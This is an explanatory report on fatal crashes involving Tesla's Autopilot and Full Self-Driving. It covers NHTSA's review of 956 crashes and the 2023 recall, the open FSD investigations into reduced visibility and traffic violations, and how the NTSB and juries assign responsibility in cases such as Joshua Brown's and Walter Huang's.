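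### Matching the reports to the news

Electrek recovers some of the missing information by matching reports to local news, as it did with Kayleigh Page's death. Its reporters work from the fields that Tesla leaves visible, in this order:

1. They take the city, state, month, road, vehicle, speed before the crash and time of day from a fatal report.
2. They convert the time, which the report gives in Coordinated Universal Time, to local time and compare it with the time that police gave for a crash in the local news.
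3. They confirm that the city, the vehicle and the fatal outcome agree.
4. They check that no other crash that month fits.
5. They set Tesla's report beside the public account and ask the investigating police force for its records, including whether it received Tesla's raw data or only the company's interpretation.

The Vineland crash was a useful test of this method. Electrek found the crash in news coverage and noted that it was missing from the federal data. The next release included it and recorded that driver assistance was on. The method still depends on sufficiently detailed press coverage, so it will tend to miss deaths that drew little attention.

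A death in Lake Mary, Florida, is harder to interpret. A semi-trailer truck hit a Tesla Model 3 from behind after the car had stopped in a travel lane of Interstate 4, killing a 43-year-old man in the car. Troopers could not explain why the car had stopped. Tesla reported that driver assistance was verified as engaged and that the car's speed was zero.

In Vineland the Tesla left its lane and hit someone else, so either the system or the driver did something wrong. The software might have steered off the road, or the driver might have taken the wheel and overcorrected. In Lake Mary the truck hit the Tesla, but the Tesla may have created the danger by stopping on the motorway. The software may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, which would be a serious fault. Or the driver may have fallen ill and the system may have stopped the car, possibly as intended. The report's narrative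 might show which happened, but Tesla has redacted it.

On 15 October 2026, Electrek listed nine matched crashes, each with one death. Tesla reported the system as verified engaged in eight of them and only as engaged in the ninth. The three more crashes that Hill and Parkinson described in November would bring the total to twelve if they come from the same investigation and none was already on the list.

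Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, is a persistent critic of Tesla. He calls the redactions "indefensible" and accuses the company of releasing details only when they help it. His views give reason for caution about which cases he features and how he explains them, but less reason to doubt that driver assistance was on, because that information comes from Tesla's own reports. He also accepts that Tesla's higher number of crashes is not necessarily a problem, because its drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than other carmakers' drivers do.

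Because the software version is blacked out, "engaged" in these reports can mean either Autopilot or FSD. Electrek sometimes infers which it was from what the car was doing. In Batavia, Illinois, the Tesla was turning left at a junction, which FSD does and Autopilot does not, so Electrek has good reason to infer FSD. In Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed Stephen Field, 82. Electrek thinks the stop sign suggests FSD, but a car on Autopilot could run one too. For crashes on motorways, where drivers use both systems, the visible fields don't show which one was engaged.

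## What the federal review of 956 Autopilot crashes found

Between August 2021 and April 2024, NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. They used video and data from the cars, along with crash narratives that Tesla withholds from the public. Their review is the fullest official account of Autopilot's role in fatal crashes, but it covers only crashes reported through August 2023.

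### Four meanings of "related to Autopilot"

Someone who calls a death "related to Autopilot" may be making any of four claims:

- Autopilot was on. A log or a manufacturer's report can show this.
- The crash would not have happened without Autopilot. To show this, an investigator has to work out what the same driver would have done with the system off.
- Autopilot's design contributed. It need not be the only cause, but it must have made the crash likelier or worse.
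- Autopilot was defective. For NHTSA this means a flaw that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The finding applies to every car with the flaw, including cars that never crash.

Whether Autopilot's design contributed to a crash is a different question from whether the crash would have happened without Autopilot. If a Tesla's owner would not have attempted a long night drive without Autopilot, a crash on that drive would not have happened without it, yet few people would blame the software. Weak warnings may contribute to a crash by encouraging a driver to look at a phone, even though that driver might have done so in any car.

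NHTSA's review is most useful for understanding Autopilot's design and defects. The agency did not estimate how many of the crashes would have happened if the same people had been driving without Autopilot.

### How NHTSA sorted the crashes

The investigation began with eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22002), a deeper stage of inquiry. By December 2023, the agency had sent investigators to at least 35 Tesla crashes in which 17 people died, AgriNews (2023) reported.

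NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two rounds of work. In the first, investigators studied in detail 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, using event data recorders, logs and video from the cars' cameras. In the second, they reviewed 510 crashes reported through the Standing General Order between August 2022 and August 2023. They relied mainly on Tesla's narratives for these, because Tesla supplied video and logs for only some of the crashes. Where video and logs were missing, they judged how confident to be from Tesla's list of the material it said it held.

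The agency then sorted all 956 crashes by type:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Kept for analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 | Yes |
| The Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 | Yes |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 | Yes |
| FSD Beta was in use | 75 | 1 | No |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 | No |
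| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 | No |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot was not fully on | 81 | 7 | No |
| Other | 37 | 0 | No |
| Total | 956 | 29 | 467 kept, 489 set aside |

FSD Beta was the test version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla let customers use on public roads. "Fully on" means Autosteer and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control were both running, so a crash with only cruise control running did not count as an Autopilot crash.

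NHTSA set aside 489 crashes, some for reasons that do not clear Tesla of blame. It could not tell what had happened in 131 of them, including four fatal crashes, and the FSD Beta crashes involved a different system. The table does not give an exact number of fatal crashes with Autopilot on, because one row combines crashes in which Autopilot was not fully on with crashes that were unrelated for other reasons.

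The two rounds produced different results for fatal crashes. In the detailed study, 9 of the 15 fatal crashes were frontal collisions of the kind NHTSA kept, and the agency blamed another vehicle for none of them. In the second round, only 4 of the 14 were such collisions, and NHTSA blamed another vehicle for another 4. The reliance on Tesla's narratives may have affected the sorting, because a company writing about its own product has a reason to stress other people's mistakes. But the numbers are small, and the mix of crashes may have changed. NHTSA itself thought the second round supported the conclusions of the first.

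### Twenty-nine fatal crashes, and how many deaths

Many reports described the 29 fatal crashes as 29 deaths. One News Page's *NHTSA Opens Recall Query Into Tesla Autopilot Safety Concerns Following Software Update* reported "29 fatalities", and Quartz linked Autopilot to "more than 200 crashes and 29 deaths". Quartz also seems to have combined two rows of the table, since the 211 frontal collisions included 13 fatal crashes and the full set of 956 crashes included 29.

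The 29 fatal crashes killed at least 32 people. NHTSA counted 18 deaths in the 15 fatal crashes of the detailed study, and each of the 14 fatal crashes in the second round killed at least one person. So "29 deaths" is too low for the whole review. It is also about twice the 14 deaths that the agency connected with misuse of Autopilot in the 13 frontal crashes.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, describes these as "at least 13 crashes" in which foreseeable driver misuse "played an apparent role". "At least" allows for the crashes that NHTSA could not classify, and "apparent" indicates that the agency inferred a pattern from the evidence but had not proved the cause of each death.

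### What the drivers did before impact

In the frontal collisions, Autopilot typically could not detect or respond properly to an obstacle, and the driver did not respond either. These crashes were often severe because the car hit the obstacle at high speed. In one such crash in July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, drove at highway speed into the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across the road.

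To find out whether the drivers could have reacted, investigators measured how long each hazard would have been visible to someone watching the road. They had enough data to do this for 109 of the 143 frontal collisions in the detailed study:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
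| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 500 feet in that time, which is normally enough to stop on a dry road. When the hazard appeared less than two seconds before impact, an attentive driver might not have avoided the crash, but NHTSA thought prompt action could still have made it less severe.

Investigators also examined what drivers had done in 135 incidents. In 82 percent, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78 percent, the driver either did not steer or steered less than a second before impact.

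These figures come only from crashes, and drivers who brake in time mostly don't crash, so the figures can't show how often people on Autopilot stop paying attention, or whether they do so more than other drivers. People in ordinary cars also run into stopped vehicles because they are looking elsewhere. The review would be stronger evidence against Autopilot if NHTSA had compared these figures with the same measurements from similar crashes in which no driver assistance was on.

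NHTSA found that the drivers had crashed even though they met the Tesla monitoring system's requirements for showing that they were engaged, such as keeping some force on the steering wheel. The agency saw crashes with late or no evasive action on every version of Tesla's hardware.

The other two types of crash killed nobody in the review. In the first, cars on Autosteer lost grip on wet or otherwise slippery roads and left their lane almost at once, often hitting a barrier. Tesla recommended against using the system in such conditions, but the car allowed it. In the second, the driver nudged the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without realising it. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. In the detailed study, 43 of these 55 crashes happened within five seconds of the nudge.

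### The "critical safety gap"

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence because it was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, but it did too little to make sure that drivers were still watching. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

This conclusion makes both the drivers and Tesla responsible. The drivers should have been paying attention, as Tesla had instructed. But if Tesla can predict that many people will stop supervising a system that seems to manage without them, it can design the system to address that. In NHTSA's view, a warning in the manual isn't enough, and a Level 2 system should help the driver supervise it.

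NHTSA also examined Level 2 systems from other carmakers and called Tesla "an industry outlier". One difference was that Tesla's steering wheel resisted when a driver on Autopilot tried to adjust the car's course by hand, and Autosteer then switched off. The other systems the agency tested let the driver steer, paused lane-centring and then resumed it automatically. Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and it also let them cancel Autosteer by accident.

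The comparison shows that Tesla had workable alternatives, but not that the other makers' cars crashed less. Carmakers differ in how many of their crashes they hear about, so in judging the systems NHTSA looked at how the crashes had happened and whether the driver could have avoided them, as well as the number of reports.

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers mostly used words such as "assist" or "team", which suggest that the driver and the system work together. NHTSA wrote that Tesla's name "may" lead people to trust the car too much, which is plausible, but the agency gave no estimate of how many drivers the name had misled. The California DMV had begun its own case against the name before NHTSA published its criticism.

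### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in meetings from October to December 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autosteer built for the US market up to 7 December. Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update.

Tesla wrote that in certain circumstances the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", and it estimated that all of the recalled cars had this defect. But it said it was recalling them to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and it stressed the driver's responsibility for the car.

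NHTSA nevertheless wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the recall notice. Both describe controls that may not prevent misuse, but they differ over its cause. Tesla described drivers who fail to do their job and a system that could do more to stop them, while NHTSA held that the system's design had helped to make drivers inattentive. An account that cites the recall as an admission by Tesla is incomplete without this disagreement.

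Tesla also defended Autopilot's overall record, saying in a statement quoted by EV inFocus that its customers were "far safer" for having the choice to use the system. It offered its own crash figures per mile as proof. NHTSA did not accept that anyone knew the true crash rate, because Tesla does not hear about every crash. Even if Tesla was right about the average, a system can prevent crashes overall and still have a defect that causes some. An airbag that saves many lives still needs a recall if a fault in it occasionally injures someone.

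The update had five main parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, an accidental nudge of the wheel switches off cruise control as well as Autosteer, and the car slows noticeably.
- Away from highways, the car demanded more attention as it approached traffic lights and other traffic controls.
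- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers whom the car had forced off Autopilot three or five times, depending on whether it had a cabin camera, lost the feature for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings appeared in larger type and higher on the screen.

Safety specialists had mixed views of the recall update. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, called it "a good initial step" but said much remained to be done, according to The Star's *Tesla critics say the Autopilot recall fixes don’t go far enough* (2023). Most of the changes made existing warnings stricter or easier to see. Autosteer still worked on roads other than the controlled-access highways Tesla intended it for, so the update left in place much of the permissiveness that NHTSA had criticised.

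### The inquiry into whether the update worked

NHTSA shared some of these doubts. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22002, it opened RQ24009, a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, with no deaths or injuries. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened when the car lost grip and five happened after the driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer, so all three types of crash had continued after the update.

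Twenty crashes in a little over four months show that the update had not ended the problem. Determining whether it had made such crashes rarer requires knowing how far people had driven with the update installed. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage, week by week, with Autopilot on and off.

The agency was also concerned about the update itself. In preliminary tests at its research centre, testers covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the update and an older version in when the warnings began. They tested only this condition, and an updated car with its camera uncovered may do better. But a driver trying to avoid monitoring can cover the camera, and some of the recalled cars have no cabin camera.

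On cars that received the update after sale, the one-pull setting was off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. The people most likely to need it were those who did not realise they could cancel Autosteer by accident, and they had little reason to look for it.

NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left two related changes out of the recall, one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and another concerning high-speed collisions in turning lanes. A recall puts a safety fix under federal supervision, and a carmaker that sends out the fix as an ordinary update avoids declaring a defect.

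Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, took NHTSA's letter as evidence that the recall had done little. He told Krisher that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". The letter raises serious doubts, but it contains questions and preliminary results, and NHTSA wrote it before reaching a conclusion.

It still has not published one. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) extended Tesla's deadline for answering seven of the questions to 28 August 2024 because the agency had changed its document upload system. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations* still listed the inquiry as open in April 2026, and no closing document had appeared by early December.

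Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla has stopped selling Autopilot on new cars in the United States, but the outcome of the inquiry still matters because Autosteer was standard for nearly seven years (Electrek, 2026), and the cars sold with it will be on the road for a long time.

### Was Autopilot safe to release?

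NHTSA had investigated Autopilot once before, opening a case in June 2016 after Joshua Brown's death in Florida and closing it in January 2017 without finding a defect. The agency noted that Tesla had considered how drivers might misuse the system, for example through distraction, and it accepted the company's response. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

The later recall is the stronger evidence because NHTSA had far more crashes to examine by then and looked much more closely at how drivers behaved. But the 2017 decision still matters in judging Tesla's conduct, because for several years the company could point to a federal investigation that had looked at the risk of misuse and ended without a recall. That excuse weakened as similar crashes accumulated.

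NHTSA's findings give some official support to Altman's view that Autopilot was "far from a safe thing" for Tesla to release. The agency found that the design was defective, that the misuse was foreseeable and that other carmakers had chosen better safeguards. The problem also spanned multiple releases, since the recall covered every version of Autosteer before the update, in cars built as far back as 2012.

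The review supports criticism of Autopilot's safeguards more strongly than it supports the view that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off the market. NHTSA let people keep using Autosteer and accepted an update as the remedy, though it now doubts that the update was adequate. It also did not calculate whether more or fewer people would have died if Tesla had never sold the system. Someone who thinks Autopilot prevents many ordinary crashes could accept every finding in the review and still think Tesla was right to release it but should have monitored drivers better.

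Altman's count was more than 50 deaths related to Autopilot. If "related to" means that Autopilot's design appears to have contributed, the review supports a count of at least 14 deaths in the United States, in crashes reported up to August 2023. Outsiders cannot update that figure because Tesla redacts the details they would need to classify later crashes in the same way.

Altman's own ride is a poor example of what mostly worried NHTSA, which was drivers who had come to trust the car enough to look away. He felt at once that the car was unsafe, and a person who feels that way is likely to keep watching the road.

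## Deaths under Full Self-Driving and the federal investigations of it

Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA has a reliable count of people who have died with FSD on. The critics' dataset lists two, which is almost certainly too low, and it may list some FSD deaths under Autopilot. NHTSA knew of three fatal crashes by mid-2024. It had set one aside in its Autopilot review, which covered crashes reported up to August 2023. A Tesla on FSD then killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023, and another killed a motorcyclist near Seattle in 2024 (Krisher, 2024, *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*).

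Altman wrote "Autopilot", which Tesla no longer sells on new cars in the United States. Tesla still sells FSD on them, and NHTSA has two open defect investigations into FSD.

### Why the Autopilot findings do not carry over

In the worst Autopilot crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system typically failed to respond to something ahead, and many of the drivers had time to see it. FSD makes its own turns and lane changes, so it can also steer a car into danger that did not exist a moment earlier. If FSD pulls out against a red light, the driver has to notice the car moving and stop it before cross traffic arrives. Pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming cars are also much closer on city streets.

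Recent versions of FSD also monitor the driver differently from Autopilot. They rely mainly on the cabin camera instead of force at the steering wheel, which could be an improvement. But FSD does far more of the driving, so its users have more reason to trust it and look away. NHTSA has not published figures that show which effect is larger. Its finding about drivers who cancelled Autosteer by accident has even less bearing on FSD, because it concerned how Autopilot's two functions switch off.

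FSD also changes with each software update, so a fatal crash in 2023 is weak evidence about the version on sale in late 2026. A good record for the new version would not excuse the old one. NHTSA can sort the crashes by version, but outsiders cannot. The agency also asked Tesla for monthly mileage under FSD, Autopilot and manual driving separately, in a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

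### What an open investigation means

NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects complaints and crash reports and questions the manufacturer. It can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a closer technical study. This second stage typically takes up to 18 months and is the last before NHTSA closes the case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. If NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla refuses to recall the cars, a panel decides whether the agency should force a recall (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*).

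NHTSA opens a case when it thinks reports deserve study, before it has made any finding, and some of the reports are allegations that nobody has checked. Of the two Autopilot cases, only the second led to a recall. Krisher reported that by October 2024 Tesla had recalled FSD twice under pressure from NHTSA, once because the software rolled slowly through stop signs and once because it broke other traffic laws. Both times, NHTSA pressed Tesla to change the software even though the driver was legally responsible for obeying the law.

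| | Reduced visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | PE24031, now EA26002 | PE25012 |
| Opened | 17 October 2024, upgraded 18 March 2026 | 7 October 2025 |
| Vehicles covered | 3,203,754 | 2,882,566 |
| Incidents | 9 crashes, with 6 more incidents to analyse | 58 at opening, including 14 crashes |
| Deaths | 1 | None at opening |
| Alleged fault | FSD does not detect that its cameras are impaired, or warns the driver too late | FSD runs red lights, enters oncoming lanes and uses the wrong lane at junctions |
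| Stage | Engineering analysis | Preliminary evaluation |

The vehicle totals are NHTSA's estimates of cars equipped with FSD, and they largely cover the same cars. They don't show how many owners use the system. No decision in either case had appeared by early December 2026.

### The death in Rimrock and the impaired cameras

On 28 November 2023, a 2021 Model Y running FSD hit and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to the software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA has not said so.

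Rimrock was one of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust that led the agency to open its first FSD case, as NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records. A second crash injured someone. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, and in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) it described a failure that runs roughly like this:

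1. Glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, so FSD has no other kind of sensor to fall back on.
2. A "degradation detection system" should register the problem and alert the driver.
3. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system missed common road conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact.
4. The driver then has little or no time to take over.

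Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A driver who is watching the road can see fog or a low sun without being told, which is why Tesla requires supervision. But a camera and a human eye can fail in different conditions, and a driver who can still see fairly well has no way of knowing that the cameras cannot. NHTSA wrote in July that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in.

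If a more sensitive warning system treats every patch of glare as a hazard, the car will slow down or brake unnecessarily, and another vehicle may hit it from behind. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce such false alarms, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real problems. It also asked why Tesla had turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla made that change after the Rimrock crash, so it can't have contributed to it, but a quieter warning could affect later crashes.

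Tesla's main response to the nine crashes is that an update to its detection system might have affected three of them if the cars had had it at the time. Newsday (2026) reported that those three crashes "would not have occurred", a much stronger claim than NHTSA recorded. Even if correct, Tesla's analysis gives no reason to think the update would have changed the other six. According to NHTSA, Tesla had also told investors in April 2025 about a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Eleven months later, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

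NHTSA has also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that somebody at Tesla thought radar helped in these conditions, but a title alone is weak evidence, and the document isn't public.

The nine crashes are probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD on, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also asks here only for crashes in which FSD was on within 15 seconds of impact, instead of the 30 seconds it uses for its general crash reports.

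Michael Brooks, who heads the non-profit Center for Auto Safety, saw the case as a change of approach. He told Krisher that NHTSA had previously put "the onus on the driver rather than the car" and was now examining whether the system could detect hazards at all. That was a fair reading in 2024, when the alleged fault was that FSD did not react properly to poor visibility. NHTSA has since narrowed the alleged fault to a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. As with Autopilot, the agency is still asking whether Tesla gives drivers what they need to supervise the car, but the immediate problem now includes a limit of the software as well as inattentive drivers.

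Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. The company had until 23 September to answer the question about false alarms, according to NHTSA (2026). If the engineering analysis takes the usual 18 months, it will end around September 2027.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

The second investigation began with 58 incidents, 44 of them from complaints by the public. Fourteen of the 58 were crashes, which injured 23 people, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla on FSD ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. Other reports describe cars that crossed double yellow lines, turned into oncoming lanes or went straight from a lane marked for turning.

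At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. This matters a lot for the driver's share of the blame, because someone whose car is waiting correctly at a red light has little reason to expect it to set off again. NHTSA accepts that the driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law, but it wants to establish whether some of FSD's manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" by coming too suddenly for anyone to stop them. PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* reported that many drivers told regulators they had received no warning.

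Those accounts come from people who have a reason to blame the car, but several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state's police and transport authority and concluded that the problem there might be repeatable. Different drivers are unlikely to have made the same mistake at the same lights by chance. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, which is to the company's credit, but this does not show that FSD handles other junctions correctly.

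By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports that might be relevant. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) included violations at railway crossings in the alleged defect. In Pennsylvania, a Tesla on FSD drove onto the tracks, and its driver and passenger got out minutes before a freight train hit it, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. For every crash, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the car's view of the signals, its planned path, any alerts, and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals.

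That evidence could show whether the drivers had a real chance to prevent the crashes, but it has been slow to arrive. Tesla wanted more time to review thousands of records by hand, and regulators moved the deadline for key answers from January to 23 February 2026, Reuters reported in *Tesla gets 5-week extension in US probe of Full Self-Driving traffic violations* (2026). NHTSA (2026) recorded another extension, to 13 April, for some of the remaining answers. Sina wrote that the case was still a preliminary evaluation in early September.

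The zero in the deaths column is NHTSA's count from October 2025, and the agency has not published a later one. Electrek has since matched a death at a junction in Batavia, Illinois, to a car that was probably using FSD, so the zero may be out of date.

In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, which have no human supervisor in the driver's seat, speed in school zones. The petition cites three social media videos as evidence and no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). Its decision will reveal little about FSD in customers' cars, where a driver is supposed to intervene.

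### Special crash investigations

NHTSA also runs special crash investigations, each of which reconstructs one collision in detail from the damaged vehicle, the scene and whatever data survive. Shepardson and Dey reported that the agency usually opens more than 100 a year into new technology and other safety problems, and that earlier ones helped it develop rules on air bags. By June 2026, nearly 50 of these investigations had involved Teslas in which driver assistance was suspected to have been in use.

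Such an investigation can establish whether the system was on, what the car did and when the driver braked or steered. It may also show that suspicion of FSD was wrong or incomplete, as in the Katy crash, where the driver had overridden the system.

Reconstructing one crash can't show how often a fault occurs or whether it affects every car with the same software. Answering those questions requires a defect investigation, which NHTSA may open in response to a series of similar crashes.

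### Tesla's defence and the Model Y tests

Tesla defends FSD with its own figures for crashes per mile. It has also repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, as Krisher noted. That argument is weaker because Tesla and Musk have not always described the system that way in public. In its July letter, NHTSA listed 15 examples of their promotion and asked whether each was accurate. When a user of version 14.2.1 asked whether it was possible to text while driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning the seat back with FSD on. Tesla posted that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions".

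These posts undercut Tesla's warnings and bear directly on whether the company could have foreseen misuse, but they do not show why any of the nine visibility crashes happened. Version 14.2.1 came out about two years after the Rimrock death, and NHTSA has not published evidence that any of the drivers had seen such posts.

Tesla can also note that in 2026 the Model Y passed the driver-assistance tests NHTSA had added to its New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for buyers. The tests cover four features: a warning about vehicles in the blind spot, an intervention that stops the driver from moving into one, lane-keeping assistance, and automatic braking for pedestrians. Testers run set manoeuvres on a track and check whether the car responds.

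Passing the four tests is evidence that the Model Y can detect some hazards that kill people, including a pedestrian in its path. But the tests cover features that assist a human driver, not FSD. A car could pass all four and still, on FSD, pull away from a red light or fail to warn its driver that sun glare was blocking its cameras' view.

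## How investigators and courts divide responsibility for a crash

When a Tesla crashes with driver assistance on, Tesla usually holds the driver responsible. Its critics usually answer that the company could have predicted how people would misuse the system. The NTSB accepted parts of both arguments in its investigations of two early deaths, and a Florida jury did the same in 2025. Other juries have sided entirely with Tesla.

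### Tesla's argument and the reply to it

Tesla put most of its case in Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), a response to a Washington Post article about Autopilot crashes. As a series of premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. The car tells the driver to supervise it at all times.
2. The driver agrees to do so, and can switch the system off at any moment.
3. A driver who was paying attention would have avoided the crash.
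4. The driver is therefore responsible.

It is hard to dispute that Tesla told drivers to pay attention and that they agreed, since nobody can turn on Autopilot without accepting the terms. Whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash depends on the case. NHTSA's review of 956 crashes included many in which the driver had plenty of time to react and a few in which almost nobody could have reacted in time.

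If all the premises are true, they show that the driver is responsible, but someone else may be too. A factory worker who reaches into an unguarded machine is careless, but so is the owner who left off the guard. To clear itself completely, Tesla has to show that the driver's conduct was the only cause relevant to responsibility.

Critics reply with an argument from foreseeable misuse:

1. People who supervise a system that works nearly all the time tend to stop watching it.
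2. Tesla knows this, or should.
3. Tesla could have built the system to keep drivers watching, or to work only where it was designed to work.
4. Tesla therefore shares the responsibility when a driver stops watching and someone dies.

Experts use the term "automation complacency" for the tendency to stop watching an automated system. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* attributes it to boredom and too much faith in the system. This explanation is about people in general, though, and a particular driver may have picked up a phone for reasons unrelated to Autopilot.

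Foreseeable misuse is also not enough by itself to make a carmaker liable. Every carmaker can foresee that some customers will speed or drive drunk, and courts do not make carmakers pay for all of those crashes. In a court motion, Tesla (2025) argued that virtually any safety feature, "from the seatbelt on up", may embolden a reckless driver. The case against Tesla therefore depends mostly on whether it had a practical, safer design available and whether that design would have changed the outcome.

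### Probable cause, defect and comparative fault

Three bodies may judge the same crash, and each answers a different question.

- **The NTSB** can include several causes and contributing factors in its probable cause. It does not give them percentages or decide who is legally liable. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.
- **NHTSA** decides whether a whole group of vehicles is defective.
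- **A civil jury** decides whether a company owes money to particular people. It judges whether the product was defective under state law, which differs from NHTSA's test. Under comparative fault, it then divides responsibility among the people and companies involved in percentages that add up to 100.

The NTSB can therefore conclude that a design contributed to a death, NHTSA can decline to order a recall, and a jury can award damages, all without contradicting one another. A prosecutor may also charge the driver with a crime, but a conviction would not settle whether Tesla was partly at fault, because the criminal court judges only the defendant.

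### Joshua Brown, Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Model S on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across his path. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the speed limit. Neither Brown nor the car had braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

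The NTSB reported in 2017 that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to his relying too much on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The system was not designed to recognise a truck crossing from the side.

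Tesla's premises are fairly well supported here. The company had warned Brown, and the NTSB found that both drivers had enough of a view to prevent the crash. But the truck driver had broken a basic rule of the road, so he would have shared responsibility with Brown even if Tesla had none. The 25 seconds are also good evidence for the critics. A system that accepts so little contact for so long does little to check whether a driver is watching the road, although having hands off the wheel doesn't prove that the driver is looking away.

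NHTSA had closed its own investigation eight months earlier without finding a defect. It had judged the automatic braking partly by what such systems could do in 2016, when they were mainly designed to prevent rear-end collisions. The NTSB could ask what would have helped, even if no rule or industry standard required it.

The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to tell whether drivers were engaged. By February 2020 the other five had responded and Tesla had not. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, was still pressing Musk for a response in October 2021.

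### Walter Huang, California, 2018

Walter Huang's car created the danger in his crash, whereas another driver had created it in Brown's. On 23 March 2018 Huang was driving a Model X on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, where an exit lane splits from Highway 101. About six seconds before impact the car began steering left, into the paved triangle between the lanes. It then sped up towards the cruising speed Huang had set and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph.

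The car did not detect Huang's hands on the wheel during those six seconds, and he neither braked nor steered away. A game was active on his phone. In 2020 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the triangle because of the system's limitations, and Huang's failure to respond. It attributed that failure to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by the game. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

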